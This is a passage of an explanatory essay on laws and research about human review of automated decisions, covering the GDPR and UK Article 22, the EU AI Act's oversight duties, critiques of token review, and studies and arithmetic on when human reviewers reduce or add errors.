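Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation which cases do or don't have meaningful human involvement, and add to the safeguards. This power could make the law clearer, but a government could also use it to declare a quick sign-off meaningful. Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

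For now organisations have to rely on the ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, which has long required reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. Reviewers must also have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. This is much like the EU test, but the consequences of failing it differ. A British lender whose reviewers fail the test has usually made a permitted decision without the required safeguards, rather than a forbidden decision. The employers whom the ICO interviewed about recruitment are at risk of this mistake, as many had not realised that their software was making decisions on its own.

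The UK approach gives up human involvement before most decisions and relies on people to object afterwards. It therefore protects applicants only to the extent that they know they can object and are able to wait for an answer.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It doesn't prohibit automation as such or require a person to make or approve each decision, so under Baum and Laux's distinction, an organisation can satisfy it with a "switch" and no "gate".

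The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and software for sorting job applications among the high-risk uses. The Act's annex also includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so it would cover our benefits office if the office's system counts as AI. According to the Act's preamble, a program that only carries out rules that people wrote in full does not count as AI. Article 14 therefore imposes no duty when such a program refuses someone's rent money, although Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

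Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, which must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) Understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A reviewer should know, for example, that the system often misreads the income of self-employed people.
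- (b) Remain aware of automation bias. The Act mentions systems that make recommendations in particular.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "risk 0.7", the reviewer needs to know what the number measures and which facts produced it.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in its operation or halt it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. At the benefits office, a supervisor might stop the evening's refusals from going out after noticing that the system has read every payslip in the wrong currency.

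Points (a), (c), (d) and (e) concern abilities that an inspector could examine fairly directly. Point (b), however, requires awareness of automation bias, and someone can be aware of the bias and still suffer from it. The five points don't explicitly require the provider to reduce the bias or measure how often reviewers catch errors, though the general duty of effective oversight might.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

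A simple calculation shows why "separately" is important. Suppose each checker would catch 60% of wrong matches and reject 2% of right ones. If their errors are independent, both will confirm a wrong match only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 40% for a single checker. But about 4% of right matches will fail, because either person can block them. If the second checker simply trusts the first, about 40% of wrong matches will still be confirmed. Even without conferring, two people who look at the same blurred image may make the same mistake. EU or national law can also set the rule aside as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match may do the most damage.

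### What the deployer must do

Even a well-designed override button doesn't help if staff have no time to use it, so Article 26 places duties on the deployer. The deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. As far as it controls the input data, it must make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a serious risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must normally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

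Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers that use a listed high-risk system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people. This second duty applies even if a human makes the final decision, so it covers applicants whom Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. The same is true of Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to an explanation of the system's role.

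Article 26 doesn't expressly require deployers to give reviewers enough time. "Necessary support" can reasonably include it, since reviewers need time to use their training and authority. But a deployer could also read the phrase as meaning a manual and a help desk, and the article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. The Act also doesn't expressly protect reviewers who often override the system.

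### Dates and missing standards

None of these duties binds deployers yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The rules for listed uses, such as benefits, hiring and credit, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026. Systems already in use may get longer. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

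One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The EU presumes that a system complies with the Act's requirements if it meets the relevant harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the research service reports that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management systems for AI providers. Standards on human oversight, risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were still in development.

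The missing oversight standard could clarify some of the vague parts of Article 14, for example by requiring providers to test reviewers on cases with known errors. It could also reduce the article's five points to a checklist of screens and buttons. The drafters' choice will matter a lot, since most providers will probably follow the standard more closely than the article.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) says the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the EU mainly bought itself time. Someone who wants stronger oversight could make the same complaint, since applicants must wait until December 2027 for duties whose practical meaning is still unsettled. Until then, they must rely mainly on Article 22.

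### California, Canada and platform work

California restricts automated decisions and defines human involvement fairly exactly. Its privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To be exempt, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise it must notify consumers beforehand, explain the technology's use on request and usually let them opt out. It can often omit the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a person who can overturn the result.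 The regulations apply to businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits office.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that decide, so a department can't avoid it by having an official sign off on the system's decisions. The department fills in a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels of impact. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels people must intervene at specified points and a person must make the final decision. The government amended the directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to bring existing systems into line. Because the duties depend on the level of impact, departments have less reason to argue about whether a particular reviewer counts as human involvement,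 though they may argue about the questionnaire instead.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must also employ enough staff to oversee their automated systems effectively. At least every two years, they must evaluate the systems' effects with workers' representatives. The overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. This protection addresses overseers' fear of their managers more directly than anything in Article 26 of the AI Act. Workers can also request a review of important decisions and must receive a reply within two weeks.

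### A reviewer with 25 seconds

Suppose the benefits office is in the EU, its system counts as high-risk AI, and the AI Act's duties already apply. It receives 10,000 applications a day, and each of its ten reviewers must approve every decision assigned to them in about 25 seconds. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, that is enough time for roughly 100 words. Here is how such a reviewer would probably fare, including under the UK's rules:

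| Requirement | Reviewer with 25 seconds per case |
|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines: authority and competence to change the decision | Can pass, if the reviewer is trained and managers accept overrides |
| GDPR guidelines: consideration of all the relevant data | Fails for most claims, but may pass if a single fact settles the claim |
| UK Article 22A: meaningful involvement | Probably fails for most claims, so the office owes the safeguards in Article 22C |
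| AI Act, Article 14(4): a system that people can understand, interpret, override and stop | Can pass, because this depends mostly on the system's design |
| AI Act, Article 26(2): competence, training, authority and support | Passes on paper, but fails if support includes enough time |

The two EU laws would treat a failure of oversight differently. If the reviews are only token, the GDPR treats all those decisions as solely automated, and the office has been acting unlawfully unless a national law authorises such decisions. If such a law exists, the office could have dropped the 25-second reviews altogether, provided it gave applicants the safeguards that law requires. Under the AI Act, the office would still need people who monitor the system and can stop it, even if it dropped the reviews.

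The office could hire ninety more reviewers and return to 4.2 minutes per case, or it could seek a law that lets the system decide alone. Under such a law, if 3% of applicants object, the ten reviewers could spend half their day on those 300 files, at seven minutes each, and the other half checking a sample of 500 decisions at 4.2 minutes each. No one would review the remaining decisions, more than nine thousand a day. This arrangement could still plausibly satisfy both laws, whereas having the ten reviewers sign every decision could breach both.

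## The view that human oversight is a false safeguard

Some critics think a law requiring human review can leave people worse off than no such law. Suppose the benefits office wanted to let its system refuse claims on its own. Councillors and journalists would ask how often the system is wrong and whether the office should use it at all. If the office adds ten reviewers with 25 seconds per file, many of those people will stop asking, though most of the errors remain. When a wrong refusal later comes to light, it has a reviewer's name on it. The critics object that the requirement makes bad systems acceptable and shifts the blame for their errors onto junior staff.

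### Green's survey of 41 policies

The fullest version of this argument comes from Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He gathered three kinds of document: laws and bills, guidance from governments or bodies they had appointed, and papers about two controversial types of American risk score. Criminal courts use one type. The other, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, helps child welfare staff decide which families to investigate. Green searched for recent laws on AI and privacy, followed up academic articles and news stories, and looked for documents from the scores' vendors and managers. He found 41 documents that gave official rules or guidance on human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by their central principle:

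| Approach | Documents | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | All laws or bills, including the GDPR |
| Insist on human discretion | 14 | 1 law, 3 guidance documents, 10 on the American risk scores |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 laws or bills, 5 guidance documents |

This is not a random sample, and Green picked the risk scores because they were controversial, so the proportions are weak evidence about governments in general.

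Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people can't reliably do what the policies require. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions don't cover many of the most disputed systems, because a judge or social worker already makes the final decision, and an organisation can escape the restrictions by adding a token reviewer. Policies that rely on discretion depend on officials knowing when to depart from an algorithm's advice, and most of the research he cites suggests that they don't. Policies that require "meaningful" input call for reviewers who can disagree with the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information, but none of the seven documents gives a standard for judging whether a particular review is meaningful.

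The second flaw, which Green presents as a consequence of the first, is that the policies legitimise faulty algorithms and let the people who chose those algorithms avoid responsibility. Approving a system on condition that people check its decisions would be a reasonable compromise if reviewers caught nearly all of its errors. If they catch few, the condition stops people from objecting to the system but leaves most of its errors uncorrected.

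Only part of the second flaw depends on the first, however. Good evidence that reviewers catch errors would refute the charge of false security, but it would not answer people who think the police should never use facial recognition, however accurate it is. Green thinks effective reviewers would make that objection harder to press, and that agency leaders could still use them to avoid responsibility.

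Green's main example of false security is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless. A court could consistently let a score change some sentences while forbidding judges to rely on it alone, but the Wisconsin court didn't defend Loomis's sentence that way.

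### Quasi-automation and humanwashing

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a system quasi-automated if people only rubber-stamp an otherwise completely automated process. In one of his cases, police algorithms pick out air passengers from booking records and social media, and an officer then decides whether to search them at the border. The officer can in theory ignore the algorithm, but Wagner thinks this very unlikely, partly because the police use the searches to find out whether the algorithm works. People involved with these systems told him that officers, but not the software's developers, are personally liable for mistakes.

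Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation. The reviewer:

- has little time;
- has few qualifications for the task;
- carries heavy legal liability;
- gets little support;
- has to adapt to the system, when the system should serve the reviewer;
- lacks relevant information; and
- rarely disagrees with the machine.

Liability is the most surprising item. Wagner reasons that if someone has little power but a lot of liability, the organisation probably keeps them there to take the blame.

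Rare disagreement is the least reliable sign. Suppose a regulator required the benefits office's reviewers to override 10% of recommendations. They would reverse 100 files a day, although only 50 are wrong. Even if they caught all 50 errors, they would also reverse 50 correct decisions, and the office would do no better than the system alone. Green objects to such requirements on other grounds, arguing that if an algorithm needs that many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

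Wagner himself wants to repair oversight. He would extend the legal rules for full automation to quasi-automated decisions, so that employers gain nothing from a token reviewer and have a reason to give real reviewers more time and training. As he acknowledges, the European data protection authorities' guidelines already treat token reviews this way, so much of the remaining difficulty is proving what reviewers do. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, he described people looking at an automated decision for "three to five seconds" before everyone calls the decision human.

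In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) describe the use of phrases such as "human in the loop" to present a system in the best light without mentioning its possible downsides. They compare this practice to greenwashing, which is advertising that makes a product look kinder to the environment than it is. The paper traces "human in the loop" to remote-controlled machines, where an operator receives information from sensors and sends instructions back. A benefits decision has no such return path. In everyday speech, someone "in the loop" receives information but usually needn't act on it. A person who reads the phrase in a brochure therefore can't tell whether the human controls anything.

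Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the human helps train the system or takes part in its decisions. If the human takes part in decisions, they would also ask what effect the human has and what evidence shows it. If no effect is evident, they think the claim is probably humanwashing. These questions are more useful than the complaint about the loop metaphor, since Baum and Laux's "gate" and "switch" make sense whether or not the process is a loop. The paper doesn't measure how common humanwashing is, but Wilson and colleagues plan surveys and fieldwork with people who do this kind of work.

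### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly with fewer automatic protections. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, which put the plane into a stall. The nose later rose so far that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

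French investigators blamed a combination of factors, including the system's feedback and the crew's training, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had known that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes, but she points out that the two junior pilots had little practice at flying by hand because of automation, and then had to take control in an emergency.

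Operators don't always become a crumple zone that absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the story broke after months of inquiries, and that the technicians could not see the malfunction. She writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how often operators are blamed.

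Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigation, and two officers were punished, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Experiments give some support to Elish's idea. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people to judge mistakes in bank lending, such as discrimination against applicants. Each mistake came from a team of two, and the story didn't make clear which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. This held even when they imagined being the employee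 themselves. The experiments don't show that people blame the employee more than the bank.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for harms involving generative AI. About 36% put some of it on the AI system. Told that the system could not legally be at fault, these jurors divided the blame again, and some of it moved to the victim or the user in anywhere from 27% to 73% of cases, depending on how the researchers counted. The users in the stories weren't employees checking decisions. Still, blame taken off a machine doesn't always shift to the company that deployed it.

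Fear of blame can also make reviewers worse at their job. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), 2,808 people in the United States and Germany judged a doctor whose chemotherapy dose had harmed a cancer patient. American participants rated the doctor's reasonableness at 5.16 out of 7 when the doctor gave a nonstandard dose on an AI system's advice, and at 4.74 when the doctor gave one against its advice. The 248 German doctors showed a similar difference, but German laypeople did not. A doctor who worries about being sued therefore has some reason to agree with the machine, and doctors who agree with it for that reason would catch fewer of its errors.

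Reviewers may accept the blame too. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone and chose how to respond to emergencies. Those who had only one option felt less responsible for a crash than those who had two, four or six. People with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, even though every option in the last round led to a crash. Participants may also have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have prevented. An employer could therefore make reviewers feel responsible by giving them a second option that does little good. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

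### Institutional oversight in the benefits office

Green instead proposes institutional oversight, in which the main decision comes before the system is used. The agency must first justify using an algorithm at all, then show that the proposed human role works, and finally win public approval.

The office first checks whether its plan crosses a "red line", meaning a use that should be banned however accurate the system is. Green's examples include facial recognition and predictive policing, so a benefits system probably doesn't cross one. Next, the office considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness requires rigorous tests, openness about the code and training data, and a higher standard where errors do more harm. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make most decisions that need little discretion. Where discretion matters and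 the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would leave decisions to people alone. In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and the algorithm gets a role only if research shows that it helps.

A housing claim that depends on income and rent needs little discretion, while a hardship claim like that of the woman with the funeral bill needs a lot if the rules allow exceptions. The office might therefore propose the system only for claims that need little discretion. It would still have to argue that a 5% error rate is good enough, since Green sets no threshold.

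If people are to check the system's recommendations, the office must test how well they do it. Green suggests starting with laypeople in a laboratory, because this is quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who will do the work. The office could use 1,000 old files for which it has independently established the correct answers, including 50 with wrong recommendations. Suppose reviewers with 4.2 minutes per file leave 39 errors, as in the earlier example. With 25 seconds per file, they catch only 30% of the wrong recommendations, so they miss 35 and still introduce 19 errors of their own. The total is 54 errors, more than the 50 the system makes without review. The office would learn this before the 25-second plan harmed any applicant. It should also test reviewers who work without the system, because if they make only 30 errors, using the system makes their decisions worse.

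The office then publishes its report, with a plan for monitoring reviewers after launch. For city offices, Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. The council discusses the report at a public meeting, and the office can use the system only if the council votes to approve it. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

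### Replacing human oversight or improving it

Weak evidence that reviewers catch errors does not by itself show that governments should give up on human review. The EDPS accepts much of Green's diagnosis. It says that simply adding a person is unlikely to prevent harm and should not be used to deflect accountability, but it concludes that organisations should structure oversight carefully. Adam-Prassl (2026) goes further in *The Right to a Human Decision*, arguing that the right has "failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity. He wants the law to foster human agency through mechanisms that supplement or replace humans in the loop.

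Green's position is closer to improving oversight than the word "replace" suggests. He says governments should not simply remove human oversight, and his scheme keeps reviewers wherever tests support them, but he reverses the burden of proof. He also expects some progress from better design, such as asking reviewers for a first judgement before they see the recommendation.

Green doubts that design can solve the whole problem, partly because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check them. This objection is weaker than it seems, because a reviewer who is less accurate overall can still correct the system if they have read a letter it never received. He also thinks policymakers want consistency from the machine and flexibility from the reviewer without admitting that these conflict. That is often true, but an office can reduce the conflict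 by saying which kinds of case deserve an exception. His most persuasive point is that good reviewers can't make an unjust system just. This point matters a great deal for police surveillance, but much less for a housing claim if hardly anyone minds a computer assessing it.

### Public review as another formality

Public review could also easily become a rubber stamp. An office might submit 200 pages that no councillor reads, or test its reviewers in conditions much quieter than a busy working day. Council approval could then give people the same false reassurance as human review. Green concedes that robust public participation remains "an open challenge". He demands evidence that human reviewers are effective before an agency relies on them, but offers no comparable evidence that councils stop bad systems.

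Notice-and-comment is also weaker than the approval Green asks for, because the agency still makes the final decision. Critics do have some leverage, since courts can check whether the agency responded to comments. The best reply on Green's behalf is that even a poor public report contains claims that critics can challenge. A journalist or lawyer can compare the promised hit rate with later results, whereas a 25-second review leaves only a name and a time stamp.

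### People with wrong decisions, and private firms

Institutional oversight offers little to someone whose claim the office wrongly refused this morning. Even after a successful test, the reviewers in the example still leave 39 wrong decisions a day, and a council vote doesn't correct them. Green criticises the right to ask for human intervention because it puts the burden on people who have already been harmed. But someone who needs money for this month's rent has to be able to ask somebody now, because a better-designed system next year will come too late. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* argues that explanations help people contest a decision only when combined with institutional safeguards, including genuine human oversight and rights to challenge.

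Private firms are a larger gap in Green's proposal. He believes that much of his criticism applies outside government. In 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that people who review bans on Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). But his remedy is harder to apply to firms, because no city council votes on how a bank scores loans. A financial regulator could demand the same tests before a bank uses a system, though the bank would probably claim they were trade secrets and resist publishing them. The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closest to public review inside a company. It requires platforms to evaluate their systems regularly with workers' representatives, but only once the systems are running.

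Liability law can also direct blame away from the reviewer. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law that holds the developers and deployers of automated systems liable according to their share of the fault. The law applies to discrimination claims over important decisions that such a system materially influenced, so it would not help a borrower who was refused a loan because the bank's software misread a payslip.

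## The view that more accurate machines should decide alone

Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make most decisions that need little discretion. Other researchers go further, arguing that if a machine makes fewer mistakes than the people who check it, the checks may add more errors than they remove, and an organisation may help applicants by dropping them. This argument is only about results, so someone who wants a human decision for the sake of dignity can accept all the evidence for it and still disagree.

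### Formulas, experts and bail judges

The evidence is older than modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about twenty studies comparing experts with simple formulas at predicting outcomes such as how students or parolees would fare. The formulas were at least as accurate as the experts in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly less accurate in 6% to 16%.

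One advantage of a formula is that it gives the same fact the same weight every time. Meehl also described its main weakness, which is that it can leave out a fact that should change the prediction. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he broke his leg this morning, anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Much of the dispute over human review is about how often reviewers find such a fact, and how often they only think they have.

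Bail is a good place to compare people with machines, because a judge who decides whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail is mostly making a prediction. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City. They couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they made use of the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, let the algorithm choose more of them to jail until it was as strict as the harsher judges, and compared the results. In one simulation the algorithm reduced crime by about 25% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could jail about 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. (The headline figures count failing to appear in court as crime.)

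### Judges who override a risk score

These comparisons test the person and the machine separately. In decision support, however, the person sees the machine's advice before deciding, and even a reviewer who is less accurate than the machine may improve on its advice by occasionally spotting a decisive fact that it did not take into account.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this with 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A scoring tool recommended releasing about 84% of the defendants and detaining the rest. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. They had information the tool didn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges and an official's notes on whether the defendant seemed mentally ill.

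A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated the misconduct that would have followed from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who was stricter than the tool but ranked defendants in the same order would do as well as the tool in this comparison.

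About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct, meaning missed hearings and new arrests, by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and in similar-looking cases, so they probably made better use of information the tool lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

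It would be hard to let only the best judges override. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many good judges there were, but their estimates for individuals were generally too imprecise to show which ones, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. The study is also weaker evidence about careful review, because the judges usually made up their minds from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

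### Radiologists with an AI tool

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked more closely at how experts combine a machine's evidence with their own. They asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI tool's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. An answer counted as correct if it matched the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The tool is an image classifier from 2019, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

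Even this tool was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. The radiologists did use the predictions, since the gap between their estimates and the tool's shrank by about 18%. The predictions improved their accuracy when they ruled out a disease with high confidence, but reduced it when they were uncertain.

The researchers attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the tool's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated it as an independent second opinion, although it was based on the same X-ray. When a shadow looks like pneumonia to a radiologist, the tool will often predict pneumonia too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

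The clinical history, which the tool never had, did make the radiologists somewhat more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, counting a radiologist's time as $10 per patient. If missing a disease costs less than about $100, the tool should decide almost every case alone. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, but mostly without seeing the tool's prediction. The results therefore favour leaving many X-rays to the tool alone and many others to a radiologist alone, and they give little support to the usual compromise of a radiologist with an AI assistant. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, had already called for a clear separation of roles in a 2025 editorial with the physician Eric Topol, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

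### The same people with a better model

Current AI models are much stronger than the bail tool or the X-ray classifier. The best evidence on how this changes the value of human review comes from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). In its July 2024 experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 factual statements as true or false. They could search the web, and they saw how likely OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, rated each statement to be true. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the model. They did better than the model where it was unsure. They did worse where it was confident, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement rather than because they distrusted the AI.

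A revision of August 2026 estimates what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from the middle of that year, using web search. These are the expected numbers of wrong answers per 1,000 statements:

| Who decides | With GPT-4o | With GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 267 | 136 |
| A person who sees the model's estimate | 259 | 170 |
| The best division of cases between them | 243 | 133 |

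Letting a person decide every case removes 8 errors with GPT-4o but adds 34 with Sol. Even if people decide only the about 14% of cases where they are likely to do better than Sol, they remove just 3 errors.

The figures for people working with Sol are predictions, which assume that people react to "90% likely to be true" in the same way whichever model produced the number. In practice, people might trust a better model more and so overrule fewer of its correct answers. The participants were also members of the public with small cash incentives, and a trained caseworker may do better. But one would expect the same direction of change from simple arithmetic.

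### When review reduces errors

With the benefits office's original error rate of 5%, review reduces errors only if the hit rate is more than nineteen times the false-alarm rate. More generally, let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Reviewers correct a share *e* × *h* of all cases and spoil a share (1 − *e*) × *f*, so review helps only if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

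The two sides are equal when *e* = *f* / (*f* + *h*). Review helps when the error rate is above this break-even point and does harm when it is below.

Suppose the reviewers in the benefits office have a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The break-even rate is then 0.01 / 0.41, or about 2.4%. Here is what they would do to 1,000 recommendations from three different systems:

| System's error rate | Errors without review | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
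|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 9.5 | 39.5 |
| 2.4% | 24 | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 9.9 | 15.9 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in all three rows. With the best system, however, only 10 decisions are wrong and 990 are right. The reviewers correct 4 of the errors, so they improve the results only if they wrongly override fewer than 4 of the right decisions, a false-alarm rate below about 0.4%.

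The reviewers' rates will probably change as the system improves. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would lower the hit rate and raise the break-even point. Reviewers may also become more reluctant to override the system, which would lower both rates. If both fell by half, the break-even point would stay at 2.4%, but the reviewers would do half as much good or harm.

The calculation also assumes that each case has only two possible outcomes, so that overturning a wrong decision always produces the right one. This is true when the office grants or refuses a claim, but if it sets an amount, a reviewer may notice that €400 is wrong and change it to €500 when the correct figure is €450. In such cases, only overrides that reach the right answer should count as hits.

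### When one kind of error is worse

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, and the answer can change completely if they aren't. If wrongly refusing a claim does five times as much harm as wrongly paying one, the office has to consider refusals and grants separately, because reviewers make a different kind of mistake in each.

When a reviewer checks a refusal, a hit prevents a wrong refusal and a false alarm causes a wrong payment. Review is worthwhile if 5 × *e* × *h* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, which lowers the break-even rate from 2.4% to about 0.5%. If the system wrongly refuses 10 out of 1,000 people, review still raises the number of errors from 10 to about 16, but 10 of those are wrong payments, so the total harm falls from 50 units to about 40.

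When a reviewer checks a grant, catching an error prevents a wrong payment, but overturning a correct decision takes money from someone entitled to it. The error rate at which review breaks even rises to about 11%. With reviewers like these, an office whose system has a 1% error rate should review every refusal and let the system grant claims alone. The case for letting a machine decide alone is therefore much stronger for grants than for refusals.

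Organisations may also weigh these costs differently from the people their decisions affect. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models automation as a matter of degree, with firms choosing the level of AI accuracy that minimises their costs. A lender that behaves this way may stop improving its system once further accuracy costs more than it saves the lender, even if that accuracy would greatly benefit borrowers who are wrongly refused.

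### Huq's argument against a right to a human decision

If human review can make decisions worse, a legal right to it needs a justification other than accuracy. Huq considers several for government decisions, including people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the worry that machines don't look closely enough at individuals, and the power that algorithms give to those who control them. He thinks none of these supports a general right to a human decision, and that other remedies would address the underlying problems better. For example, if a system is inaccurate, the person it affects needs an accurate one, and a human official may be no more accurate. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises his alternative as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

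His preferred right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision must also require the system to distinguish accurately between higher-risk and lower-risk people. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if the predicted risks match what happens, so that about 20% of the people with a score of 20% go on to miss their hearing. A system could meet that standard by giving everyone the average risk, which would be useless for deciding whom to release.

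Such a right would also be hard to use. An applicant can ask whether a person read her file, but she can't tell from her own refusal whether the system is accurate across thousands of cases. She would need a regulator or court that could demand the test results.

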